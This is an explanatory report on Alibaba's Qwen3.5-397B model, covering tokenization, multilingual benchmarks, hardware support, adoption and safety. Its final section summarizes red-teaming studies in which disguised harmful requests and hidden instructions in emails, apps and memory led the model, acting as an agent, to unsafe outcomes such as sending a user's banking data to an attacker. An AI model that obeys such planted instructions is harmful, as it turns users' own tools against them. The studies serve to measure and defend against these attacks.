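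A large vocabulary is not enough, because the tokenizer first cuts text into chunks, usually words, and then joins pairs of pieces only within each chunk. A common rule treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. Nepali writes many vowels as marks attached to consonants, and Unicode does not class those marks as letters, so the rule cuts Nepali words at every vowel sign.

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, trained two tokenizers with 65,536 entries each that differed only in whether they cut words at vowel signs. The one that did used 4.78 tokens per Nepali word, and the other used 1.58. Raising the share of Nepali in the training text from 5 to 95 per cent changed the first tokenizer's result by only 1.7 per cent.

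### What a shorter text saves

Suppose a sentence falls from 100 tokens to 70:

- **Price:** at the same price per token, the sentence costs 30 per cent less to send or generate.
- **Speed:** at the same number of tokens per second, the model writes it in 30 per cent less time.
- **Context:** the 262,144-token window holds about 3,740 such sentences instead of 2,620, or 43 per cent more.

The saving on a whole answer can be much smaller, because the model usually reasons before it replies. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that the models it examined nearly always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. If Qwen3.5 writes 1,000 tokens of English reasoning before the sentence, the total falls from 1,100 to 1,070 tokens, or less than 3 per cent.

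### The claimed gain of 10 to 60 per cent

Alibaba Cloud says the larger vocabulary makes encoding and decoding 10 to 60 per cent more efficient "across most languages". It does not specify the languages or texts, or explain how it measured efficiency. A 60 per cent gain would cut 100 tokens to 62.5 if efficiency means the amount of text per token, or to 40 if it means the number of tokens saved.

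VentureBeat reported that text in non-Latin scripts takes 15 to 40 per cent fewer tokens, which fits the first reading better, but it gave no source. The independent studies below measured only older Qwen tokenizers, so they show how much room there was for improvement but cannot confirm the gain.

Regmi and colleagues measured the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, which is a reasonable stand-in for Qwen3's because *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found that the two produced identical tokens for 1,000 texts. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) measured Qwen3 directly. The last column shows how much more text each token from the older Qwen tokenizer would need to hold to match the rival.

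| Text | Older Qwen, tokens per word | More efficient rival, tokens per word | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.26 | 1.23 (GPT-4o) | 2% |
| Ukrainian court decisions | 3.90 | 2.43 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 60% |
| Nepali | 6.57 | 2.32 (GPT-4o) | 183% |

English speakers have almost nothing to gain. A 60 per cent improvement would bring Ukrainian level with Llama 4 but leave Nepali at about 4.1 tokens per word. Nepali could improve by more than 60 per cent if Alibaba also changed the rule for splitting words.

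### Multilingual scores against the US models

Alibaba published results for eight multilingual tests:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | Translated academic questions | 89.5 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 88.5 |
| MMLU-ProX | Harder translated academic questions | 83.7 | 85.7 | 87.7 | 84.7 |
| INCLUDE | Local exam questions and regional knowledge | 87.5 | 86.2 | 90.5 | 85.6 |
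| NOVA-63 | Exam questions in several languages | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 59.1 |
| Global PIQA | Everyday common sense | 90.9 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 89.8 |
| PolyMATH | Translated mathematics problems | 62.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 73.3 |
| WMT24++ | Translation, scored by software | 78.8 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 78.9 |
| MAXIFE | Following instructions | 88.4 | 79.2 | 87.5 | 88.2 |

Qwen3.5 came first on NOVA-63 and nearly tied with GPT-5.2 for first on MAXIFE, but it came last of the four models compared on MMMLU, INCLUDE and Global PIQA. It trailed Gemini 3 Pro on six of the eight tests, by 1.8 to 8.3 points.

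Qwen3.5 does better against Alibaba's own models, beating Qwen3-Max-Thinking on all eight tests. The base-model results also show that its knowledge carries over better from English. The Qwen3-235B base model scored 6.1 points lower on MMMLU than on MMLU, the English original. For Qwen3.5, the gap was 2.8 points, the smallest of the five base models Alibaba compared.

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that such tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning rather than language skill. Across three models, each with and without reasoning, INCLUDE scores closely tracked scores on MMLU-Pro, an English test, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Scores on a translated mathematics test tracked those on its English counterpart even more closely, at 0.94. They also found that more than 96 per cent of Qwen3-235B's mistakes on INCLUDE in Bengali and Chinese came from missing knowledge rather than misreading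 the question.

The PolyMATH scores fit this argument less well. GPT-5.2 led on most of Alibaba's English mathematics tests but came last of the four models on PolyMATH. Qwen3.5 beat Qwen3-Max-Thinking by 8.6 points on PolyMATH, although it trailed that model on the English competition tests. Something besides mathematical ability affected these scores, perhaps language skill or the test set-up.

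### How many languages the tests cover

Alibaba averaged its MMLU-ProX scores over 29 languages and its WMT24++ scores over 55, and used 23 settings, including English, for MAXIFE. Even WMT24++ covers little more than a quarter of the 201 languages and dialects Alibaba says the model supports, so these tests provide no evidence about most of them.

Averages can also hide failures within the languages tested. If Qwen3.5 scored 86.3 in 28 languages and 40 in the twenty-ninth, its MMLU-ProX average would still be 84.7. Global PIQA scores for single languages would be imprecise, because the test has only 100 questions per language, according to *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026). At 90 per cent accuracy, the standard error would be 3 points, larger than most of the gaps between models in Alibaba's table.

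### Translation there and back

Skorobogat and colleagues tested the 397B model itself. They had each model translate 200 English texts through four languages in turn and back into English. Another AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared the result with the original and deducted points for errors, from 1 for slight awkwardness to 25 for a complete loss of meaning. A text passed if it scored at least 80.

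The team used eight chains of languages. One high-resource chain ran through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian. The two low-resource chains mixed major languages with ones that have far less written data: Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic in one, and Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani in the other. These are the percentages of texts that passed:

| Model | High-resource chains | Medium | Low |
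|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 89.5 | 82.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without reasoning | 87.3 | 76.5 | 18.2 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 80.0 | 61.0 | 1.2 |

The rise from 1.2 to 28 per cent on the low-resource chains is the best evidence that Alibaba's language expansion had an effect. But Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model with less than a tenth as many parameters, did slightly better on the same chains.

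Qwen3.5 passed 41 per cent of the time on the African chain and 15 per cent on the South American one. It could still get most single translations right, because each text went through five. If every step were equally hard and independent, a success rate of 84 per cent per step would produce the African result. One very weak language in a chain could also account for most of the failures. Qwen3-235B did not officially support Amharic or Quechua, and without a full list of the languages Qwen3.5 supports, nobody can tell whether these results count against Alibaba's claim.

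Across all eight chains, Qwen3.5 with reasoning had a pass rate of 88.1 per cent on scientific abstracts but only 45 per cent on informal texts, which included slang and idioms.

The test's results closely matched human votes on the Arena website, but that check covered only seven widely used languages. It is less certain how well the automatic judge rates Hausa or Guarani translations.

### Agent tasks in eleven languages

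A model that translates well may still perform poorly as an agent. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. The researchers, who work at Meta, translated the tasks and the phone's contents from English into ten languages. On 640 tasks per language, they checked whether each agent took the right actions and replied suitably.

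Qwen3.5-397B, set to low reasoning effort, completed 31.6 per cent of tasks in English, 10.0 per cent in Japanese and 9.2 per cent in Hindi. It averaged 18.9 per cent across the ten other languages. Japanese and Hindi have many speakers and plenty of written text, so a lack of training data probably does not explain their low scores.

Caciolai and colleagues also tested three smaller Qwen3.5 models and concluded that a larger model does not close the gap between English and the other languages. It grew from 8.1 points for the 35B model to 12.7 for the 397B. In relative terms, however, the larger model did slightly better. Its average in the other languages works out at 60 per cent of its English score, compared with 55 per cent for the 35B model.

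Some of the gap comes from flaws in the test. The team worked out the causes only for Claude Opus 4.7, where about 55 per cent of the gap came from the agent's own failures, 35 per cent from faulty translations and 10 per cent from the checking software. The shares for Qwen3.5 may differ.

### Grammar and dialogue in rarer languages

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested grammar in 101 languages. Their test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word ending, like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. They grouped the languages by the amount of text in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The largest Qwen3.5 model they tested was the 35B, and these are the results for base models:

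| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.5-35B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.0 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.2 | 95.6 | 97.8 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 88.2 |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 68.6 |

Qwen3.5 improved most in the third group, which includes Gujarati, Welsh and Breton. On the rarest languages, it scored only 16 points above guessing, and Gemma 4 did little better. These include ancient languages such as Gothic, which Alibaba may not have meant to support.

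Post-training did little harm to Qwen3.5's grammar. The post-trained 35B model averaged 82.4 per cent across all 101 languages, 1 point below its base version, while Gemma 4 fell from 85.6 to 76.1. The 397B model may do better than the 35B, but Chen and Jumelet did not test it.

A later Qwen model still struggled with rarer European languages. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using forbidden terms. Qwen3.6-35B scored 55.6 out of 100 in English, 40.1 in Maltese and 32.4 in Irish. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese and 84.9 in Irish, so a model can score well in these languages despite the small amount of public text in them.

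## Who adopted it, and on which chips does it run?

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B runs on AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei, and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads reports that its chips can run the model too. Detailed speed figures are available for NVIDIA and AMD chips, but Huawei's port comes with a single accuracy score, and Moore Threads' announcement included no figures. Users downloaded the model from Hugging Face about 837,000 times in one month in autumn 2026, but there is little public record of who uses it or for what. The smaller Qwen3.5 models reach more people, and the best-documented products and research projects build on those.

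### Why a new architecture needs new software

A kernel is a low-level routine that performs one operation on a particular type of chip. Chip makers have spent years tuning kernels for matrix multiplication and full attention, which most large language models use. A kernel for full attention cannot perform Gated DeltaNet's memory updates, so developers have to write or adapt a kernel for those updates on each type of chip.

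Most operators use a serving program, usually the open-source vLLM or SGLang, instead of working with kernels directly. The program loads the weights, groups requests from many users and manages memory. For Qwen3.5, Qwen told users to install the development versions of both programs because the model needed code not yet in the regular releases.

A serving program has to reserve a DeltaNet memory for each conversation, alongside the KV cache. By default, vLLM allows 1,024 simultaneous requests. According to vLLM's recipe for running the 397B model, a single AMD chip has room for only about 296 DeltaNet memories, so the server won't start until the operator lowers the limit.

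Reusing computation across requests is also harder. If many requests begin with the same long instructions, a server can store the KV cache for that part and cut it off where the requests diverge. A DeltaNet memory combines all the tokens so far and can't be cut back to an earlier one, so the server has to save copies at chosen points. In December 2026, vLLM still labelled this feature experimental.

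The new design caused errors even in simple tools. In a discussion on the Qwen model page, a user found that hf-mem, a program for estimating memory, treated all 60 layers as full attention, which made its KV cache estimate four times too large. It also used half the real attention head size, so the final estimate was twice the correct figure, or 30 kilobytes per token instead of 15 with 8-bit storage. The developer fixed both errors.

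The same problem arises on small devices. *Qwen3.5 0.8B*, a volunteer's conversion of the smallest Qwen3.5 model to run on Google's LiteRT software, needed its own delta-rule kernel and a new way to carry each layer's memory from one token to the next. The volunteer stored most of the weights in 8 bits but kept the delta rule and the short convolutions at higher precision, because 8-bit convolutions measurably reduced quality.

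### AMD from the first day

AMD (2026) announced support for the model on its Instinct MI300X, MI325X and MI35X chips on 16 February, the day Alibaba released it. The work went quickly because vLLM and SGLang already had DeltaNet kernels written in Triton, a programming language that can compile the same code for different chips. AMD reports that these kernels ran on its hardware without changes. Its software packages are dated 11 and 15 February, so AMD had prepared them with the Qwen team before the launch.

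AMD's announcement includes commands for starting the model and testing it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but no speed measurements. Its description of the model is also unreliable. AMD describes a vision encoder with DeepStack, which Qwen3.5 dropped, and uses an example in which 8 experts are chosen out of 64, whereas the 397B model chooses 10 out of 512.

vLLM's recipe later supplied speeds. AMD made a 4-bit version of the model that takes up 239 gigabytes, small enough for one chip with 288 gigabytes of memory. The table shows tokens per second for a single user, by the length of the prompt:

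| Chip and settings | 200 tokens | 2,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X, recommended attention kernel | 119 | 119 | 119 | 117 |
| MI355X, the kernel vLLM selects by itself | 116 | 89 | 39 | 19 |
| MI355X, recommended kernel, multi-token prediction, 8-bit KV cache | 219 | 201 | 209 | 188 |
| MI350X, recommended kernel, multi-token prediction, default KV cache | 198 | 164 | 125 | 80 |

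The first two rows use the same chip and weights but different kernels. The kernels are about equally fast with a short prompt, but with a 30,000-token prompt the automatically chosen one is six times slower. An operator who only checked that the model answered a short prompt would not notice the problem.

The fastest row uses an 8-bit KV cache, which may reduce accuracy. SGLang's developers warn that such a cache may noticeably harm results on reasoning-heavy tasks, because Qwen's 8-bit model files lack the scaling factors it needs. AMD's 4-bit version may have its own factors, but the vLLM project gives no separate accuracy figure for this setting. It does compare AMD's version with another 4-bit version that leaves the activations at 16 bits. AMD's version had a slightly worse perplexity (3.43 against 3.39), but the other version runs at about two-thirds of its speed.

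Support also depends on the serving program. SGLang's guide lists no 4-bit option for the MI355X, even though vLLM runs a 4-bit version on one. For the original 16-bit weights, the guide lists four MI355X chips or 16 of NVIDIA's older H100s.

### NVIDIA's endpoints and tools

NVIDIA let developers try the 397B model for free on its Blackwell chips, through a website or an API. They could also download it as a NIM, a package that combines a model with tuned serving software, or fine-tune it with the NeMo Automodel library, either by changing all the weights or by training a small set of added ones (LoRA). NVIDIA recommends a tutorial on answering questions about radiology images as a guide. Its announcement includes no accuracy or speed figures.

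NVIDIA later contributed a test to vLLM's recipe. It replayed 942 requests from coding-agent sessions on two B200 chips, running 16 at a time. The inputs averaged about 64,000 tokens. Each chip generated 936 tokens per second. The average gap between tokens was 8.7 milliseconds, so each request received about 115 tokens per second.

The test also measured multi-token prediction in the 397B model. With three tokens guessed at a time, the model produced 3.2 to 3.3 tokens per pass. One of those came from the main model itself, so on average slightly more than two of the three guesses were right. Code is fairly predictable, so other kinds of text may give lower numbers.

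### Moore Threads and Huawei

On 19 February, TechNode reported that Moore Threads had fully adapted Qwen3.5 to its main AI chip, the MTT S5000. The company said that training, inference (running the finished model) and quantized versions all worked, and that it had improved its library for processing long sequences. Only the 397B model was public then, so the claim presumably refers to it. Moore Threads gave no accuracy or speed figures, so the announcement is evidence only that the company got the model running.

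More is public about Huawei's Ascend chips. They need an extension called vLLM-Ascend, which first supported the 397B model in version 0.17.0rc1, a test release. According to vLLM's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B Deployment Tutorial*, the 16-bit weights need two Atlas 800 A3 servers with 16 processors each, or four older A2 servers with eight each. An 8-bit version needs half as many servers.

The 8-bit version answered 96.74 per cent of GSM8K questions correctly. This rules out a badly broken port, but GSM8K is too easy to reveal a moderate loss of quality, such as weaker reasoning on harder problems. vLLM's *Qwen3.5-Dense (Qwen3.5-2B/4B/9B)* reports a score of 95.30 per cent for the 9B model on a smaller Huawei card. The 397B model has 44 times as many parameters but solved only about 19 more of the test's 1,319 problems.

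The tutorial explains how to measure speed on Ascend chips but reports no results. Its long-text example allows 133,000 tokens, about half the model's context window. Its low-latency example allows only 16,384 tokens and uses 48 processors, with separate servers for reading prompts and writing answers. vLLM advises turning off the reuse of shared prompts in that setup because of an unresolved fault.

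Support for Ascend chips improved over the year. When the small models were released, a tutorial on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, included a step to download a special build of vLLM-Ascend. By December, vLLM's recipe covered three generations of Ascend chips and a 4-bit version of the 397B model, although its developers had not fully retested the stable release on the 910C, one of the chips covered.

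*On 8-card Ascend 910B with vLLM serving Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the client freezes*, a post on vLLM's forum, describes how the second-largest Qwen3.5 model started up but was unusable. The user sent the GSM8K questions with up to 256 running at once. The server never handled many more than 60 at once, and after 107 questions it stopped accepting new ones. The user's settings may be at fault, and a single report cannot show how common the problem is.

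### The FlagOS port

FlagOS is an open-source project that aims to let developers write AI software once and run it on many kinds of chip. It reports that it completed a "multi-chip migration" of the 397B model immediately after the release. But the version it published with that statement is for NVIDIA chips, as are all the accompanying results.

The results compare FlagOS with the usual NVIDIA software. On ERQA, a test of visual reasoning for robots, the model scored 65.28 with both, as expected from a faithful port. On the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, it scored 90 with the usual software and 100 with FlagOS. New kernels should not make a model better at mathematics, so the difference, probably three problems out of 30, is most likely due to chance.

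The software package's name also suggests that this was a limited trial, because it lists a version number for FlagOS's kernel library but "none" for its compiler, its training and serving toolkit, and its software for communication between chips. The port had 67 downloads in a month.

### Downloads of the large and small models

Hugging Face shows how often users downloaded each model in the previous month. These figures come from different dates in 2026:

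| Model | Downloads in a month | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 397B | 837,000 | 24 November |
| 397B, Qwen's 8-bit version | 144,000 | 24 November |
| 122B | 904,000 | 24 November |
| 122B, Qwen's 8-bit version | 135,000 | 24 November |
| 4B | 7,283,000 | 22 September |
| 397B, NVIDIA's 4-bit version | 292,000 | 21 August |
| 397B, Intel's 4-bit version | 37,000 | 25 June |

The November figures come from Qwen's main page. The 397B model had more downloads than its predecessor, Qwen3-235B, whose four versions from July 2025 totaled about 172,000 in the same month. It had nearly as many downloads as the 122B model, which is less than a third as large. The 4B model's monthly figure, from two months earlier, was almost nine times that of the 397B model.

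The small Qwen3.5 models are fairly capable and have the advantage of running on ordinary computers. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gave the 9B model 32 points and the 4B model 27 on its index in March, shortly after the 397B scored 45. By 23 April, the Qwen3.5 family had 2.5 million downloads on LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. The largest version in LM Studio's catalogue needs up to 21 gigabytes, so none of those downloads were of the 397B model.

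A download count measures requests for a model's files, not the number of users. A single company that downloads the model to a new server every night adds about 30 downloads a month. If all 837,000 downloads had been complete copies of the 807-gigabyte model, Hugging Face would have sent about 675 petabytes. Many of the requests were probably automatic checks or partial downloads.

Hugging Face's download count also misses a lot of use. People who use the model through an API don't download it. vLLM's instructions for Ascend chips tell operators to download the weights from Alibaba's ModelScope and recommend keeping one copy on a disk that all their servers share. Those servers might serve thousands of people without adding to Hugging Face's count.

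The daily download rate of NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-NVFP4*, the 4-bit version in the table, at most doubled between March and August, although its monthly count rose fourfold. An earlier copy of NVIDIA's page shows 69,444 downloads in the month to 2 March, but Alibaba had released the model only 14 days before that count. At the same daily rate, a full month would have brought at least 149,000 downloads.

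Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, found that its download figures differed greatly from those of CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, and from Hugging Face's own. The totals depend on which models each group includes and how it treats days with suspicious spikes. *Latest open artifacts (#19)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) introduced a measure that compares a model's downloads only with those of models of similar size, which is fairer to the 397B model than a comparison with the 4B.

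### Counting derived models

Hugging Face also counts the quantized versions that people make from each model:

| Original model | Quantized versions | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 397B | 28 | 2 March |
| 397B | 65 | 25 June |
| 35B | 258 | 31 May |
| 0.8B | 191 | 6 August |

The June counts come from Intel's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-int4-AutoRound* for the 397B and Intel's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-int4-AutoRound* for the 35B. Volunteers made about four times as many versions of the 35B as of the 397B, probably because far fewer people have a machine that can hold the 397B while they convert it.

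A model with more versions can have fewer downloads of each one. Intel's version of the 397B had 37,461 downloads in a month, compared with 8,794 for its version of the 35B a few weeks earlier. Users of the 35B had many more versions to choose from.

Some entries in these totals hardly count as new work. One of the 191 versions of the 0.8B model, *Qwen3.5-0.8B-Text-ONNX* by the user barflyman, duplicates someone else's conversion. It has an empty description and was downloaded five times in a month.

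### A speech model built on the 35B

In October 2026, Fish Audio released Drama 3, an open-weight model that turns text into acted speech. It can imitate a voice from a recording and redo a line after a note such as "softer and warmer". According to *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), the developers started from the language part of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and trained it further on several hundred billion tokens of transcribed speech and text.

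They chose it partly for its mix of layers. Drama 3 represents each second of speech as about 21.5 positions, so ten minutes of audio takes roughly 12,900 positions. Three-quarters of the layers store this history in a fixed-size memory, while the full-attention layers can look up exact details, such as the sound of a voice in the original recording.

On one H200 chip, Drama 3 generates 271 audio frames per second, or nearly 13 seconds of speech every second. Fish Audio's previous model, which used full attention and had less than a seventh as many parameters, generated 177 frames per second. The developers also replaced the part that produces the fine detail of the sound and rewrote much of the serving software, so Qwen's architecture accounts for only part of the speedup.

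### Text diffusion with the smaller models

In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin converted the 0.8B, 2B, 4B and 9B models into diffusion language models. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at each step, in any order rather than from left to right, so it needs to use the text on both sides of a blank. The researchers let the full-attention layers use later text but left the DeltaNet layers unchanged, because these can only process text in order.

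This might not have worked, because three-quarters of the layers can still use only what comes before a blank. For comparison, the team converted Qwen3-1.7B, an older model with full attention throughout and nearly the same number of parameters outside its vocabulary tables. It typically needed 2.2 times as many training tokens as the converted 2B model to reach the same prediction error. The comparison is inexact because the two models divide text into tokens differently.

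After 50 billion tokens of training, the converted 9B model outscored all three other diffusion models of similar size, whose developers had used 322 billion to 2.3 trillion tokens, on four of seven tests. Doubling the training to 100 billion tokens improved the model on only one of the seven.

This project needed the weights, because researchers can't change individual layers through an API. It also shows why researchers often choose the small models. Xue and colleagues trained four sizes under the same conditions, which would have cost far more with the 397B.

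### Who uses the 397B model itself?

Few companies or government bodies are publicly documented as using the 397B model in their own work. One of the few is Mercor, which trained it further on office tasks. Most of the other companies that mention the model sell access to it or equipment for it. Dell, for example, offers it for customers to run on their own servers, but its page for the model, which includes Qwen's model card, names no customers.

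Companies that describe their use of Qwen3.5 in detail tend to use the smaller models. Overshoot, a start-up that analyses live video, reports in *Benchmarks, tradeoffs, and live video inference across five Qwen 3.5 models* that it ran the 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B and 35B models with a delay under 200 milliseconds. For live video, that speed matters more than the extra ability of a much larger model.

The lack of named users is weak evidence that few exist. The Apache licence lets companies run the model without telling anyone, and they often choose open weights to keep sensitive data in-house.

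### Hosting and retirement

Anyone with suitable hardware may also sell access to the model. Together AI's Qwen3.5 page lists the 397B at Alibaba's international launch price. Hosts can stop offering the model at any time, as Doubleword did on 30 October 2026 when it switched to Qwen3.8 27B.

Doubleword gives no reason, but the newer model is clearly cheaper to host. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 54 gigabytes and fits on one large chip, while the 397B fills most of an eight-chip server. By August, the newer model had also scored far higher than the 397B on Artificial Analysis's index.

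Customers still have to test the replacement, because a prompt that works well with one model may fail with another. Some hosts switch models automatically. Cortecs, for example, offers a model name ending in "latest" that follows future releases in the series, according to its Qwen3.5 page. This saves work, but it can change how a product behaves even when the product's own code stays the same.

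A company with its own copy of the weights can avoid both problems. Doubleword's decision did not affect the files on Hugging Face, and the licence lets people who have copies keep using and sharing them. They still need a serving program that supports the model on their chips. In early December 2026, vLLM's recipe for the 397B included settings for version 0.32.0 of the program, and NVIDIA was still collecting speed measurements for it.

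## What is known about its safety?

Qwen reports no safety tests on the model card for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, so most of the evidence comes from outside researchers. They found that the model rarely gives harmful answers to plainly worded harmful requests in Chinese but is much less safe as an agent under attack. On Android phones, instructions hidden in apps misled it in about half of the tasks. Nobody appears to have tested and published whether the 397B model deceives people.

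### Alibaba's safety documentation

The model card lists more than 80 capability scores. The closest to a safety test is SecCodeBench, which tests secure coding. Qwen reports no refusal rates, no results for resistance to attack, and no assessment of whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into computers. Qwen has not released the promised technical report, which might have covered these.

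The US developers published safety documents for the models that Alibaba chose as rivals. Anthropic released a system card (a report on a model's risks and safety tests) for Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI updated its GPT-5 system card to cover GPT-5.2, and Google DeepMind released a model card for Gemini 3 Pro.

Alibaba also scores poorly in comparisons of companies' safety practices. Two months before the release, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked Alibaba Cloud last of eight companies, with a D− and a score of 0.98 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The July edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), ranked it sixth of nine, again with a D− but a lower score of 0.87. It got an F for risk assessment and a D− for its safety framework, the rules a company sets itself for handling dangerous models. Its best grade was a C− for current harms.

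Seven outside reviewers based the July grades mostly on public documents, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers could not credit any safety work it kept private. The grades also apply to the whole company, so they are weak evidence about how Qwen3.5 behaves.

### Harmful requests in Chinese

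Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, sent 9,415 risky queries in Chinese to four open-weight models. They started with 269 risks from a private safety policy and expressed each as a question and as a statement, which gave 538 plain queries. They then disguised these in 21 ways, such as placing the request inside a story or translating it, to produce 8,877 more. They ran the full-precision weights without outside filters and turned reasoning off. These are the percentages of answers of each kind:

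| Model | Unsafe, plain queries | Unsafe, disguised queries | Unsafe and practically useful, all queries | Refusal wording, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.93 | 11.68 | 4.24 | 53.05 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.12 | 13.65 | 5.88 | 51.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.35 | 24.87 | 13.66 | 11.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.86 | 30.05 | 18.55 | 31.72 |

Qwen3.5 did best of the four models, although on the plain queries it gave only one fewer unsafe answer than MiniMax, five compared with six. It was fairly good at resisting prompts that told it to play a character without rules. It did worse when the prompt scattered or scrambled the harmful text.

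"Unsafe" has a broad meaning here. One answer counted as unsafe because it accurately translated a French sentence calling smoking one of life's pleasures without adding a health warning. The column for practically useful answers is therefore a better guide to serious harm. AI judges assigned most of the labels, and three human experts checked samples.

The test included no US models for comparison. It also included no harmless questions, so the high refusal rate does not show whether Qwen3.5 refuses ordinary requests. Most users run the model with reasoning on, which could change the results in either direction.

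### Political censorship

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. These rules apply to Alibaba's chatbot in China but not to a person who runs the weights in another country. If Alibaba trained the model to avoid certain content, however, that training would still affect its answers there.

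The refusal rates that Yang and colleagues report are not evidence of political censorship, because none of their seven risk categories is politics, although "other" and "religious and cult-related content" could include some political material. A test for censorship would put the same political questions to the downloaded model in several languages and compare its answers with those of the hosted version. Testing only Qwen Chat would not be enough, because a hosted service can filter questions and answers outside the model.

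### Misbehaviour as an agent

A chatbot that gives a harmful answer leaves a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent can delete the files or send the money itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, tested twelve models as agents on 496 basic tasks of five kinds:

- In 46 tasks, the user asks for something harmful.
- In 181, an attacker has hidden instructions in an email, web page or other material that the agent reads.
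- In 104, the agent's stored memory already contains a malicious rule.
- In 110, the agent uses an add-on that contains malicious code.
- In 55, there is no attacker, but the request is ambiguous and a wrong guess would do damage.

Each agent worked with real tools on an isolated virtual computer. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the full record of its actions and judged what harm it had done. The table gives percentages for some of the models, averaged over the kinds of task to which each measure applies:

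| Model | Unsafe outcome | Recognized the attack | Completed the legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.9 | 75.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 27.7 | 55.9 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6 | 49.2 | 71.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.5 | 39.6 | 65.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 58.5 |

Opus 4.6 judged its own work as well as the other models', which may have biased the results in its favour. That would not explain why Qwen3.5's rate of unsafe outcomes was 13 points higher than GPT-5.4's. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, but this is little reason to doubt a result unfavourable to Alibaba's model.

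Qwen3.5 was especially weak against attacks spread over several sessions, in which an early step adds something that looks harmless, such as a rule in the agent's memory, and a later request triggers it. These attacks led to unsafe outcomes 62.4 per cent of the time with Qwen3.5, compared with 27.3 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 24.7 per cent with Opus 4.6.

Within the Qwen3.5 family, the unsafe rate fell with size, from 54.5 per cent for the 35B model to 48.6 per cent for the 122B and 43.5 per cent for the 397B. Qwen3.6-Plus, a later hosted model, had a much lower rate. Li and colleagues conclude that size helps but safety training probably matters more.

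### Instructions hidden in emails and apps

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent will read. In one *AgentCanary* task, the user asks for a summary of an email about holidays. The email contains a hidden instruction to find the user's bank password, look up recent transactions and send them to a stranger. A safe agent summarizes the email and ignores the hidden instruction.

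How often Qwen3.5 followed such instructions depended heavily on their wording. Li and colleagues tried three standard templates, which led to unsafe outcomes in 0.6, 2.2 and 24.9 per cent of tasks. The third template led to no unsafe outcomes with GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6. A developer who tested Qwen3.5 with only one of the first two templates would have thought it almost immune.

The model did much worse on phones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, built 142 tasks in 13 Android apps, with hidden instructions in messages, web pages, social media posts, stored files and the output of tools. A program checked the phone afterwards, for example to see whether the agent had sent an email to the attacker, and an AI judge settled unclear cases. The percentages leave out runs in which the agent never reached the hidden instruction:

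| Model | Attack succeeded at least partly | Resisted and finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 51.6 | 46.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.2 | 43.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5 | 44.2 |

Each model had about 120 usable tasks, so the differences among the last three are too small to mean much. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly more vulnerable, so this weakness is not specific to open-weight or Chinese models. Chen and colleagues suggest that a more capable agent may be easier to exploit, because it can carry out more of what the attacker wants.

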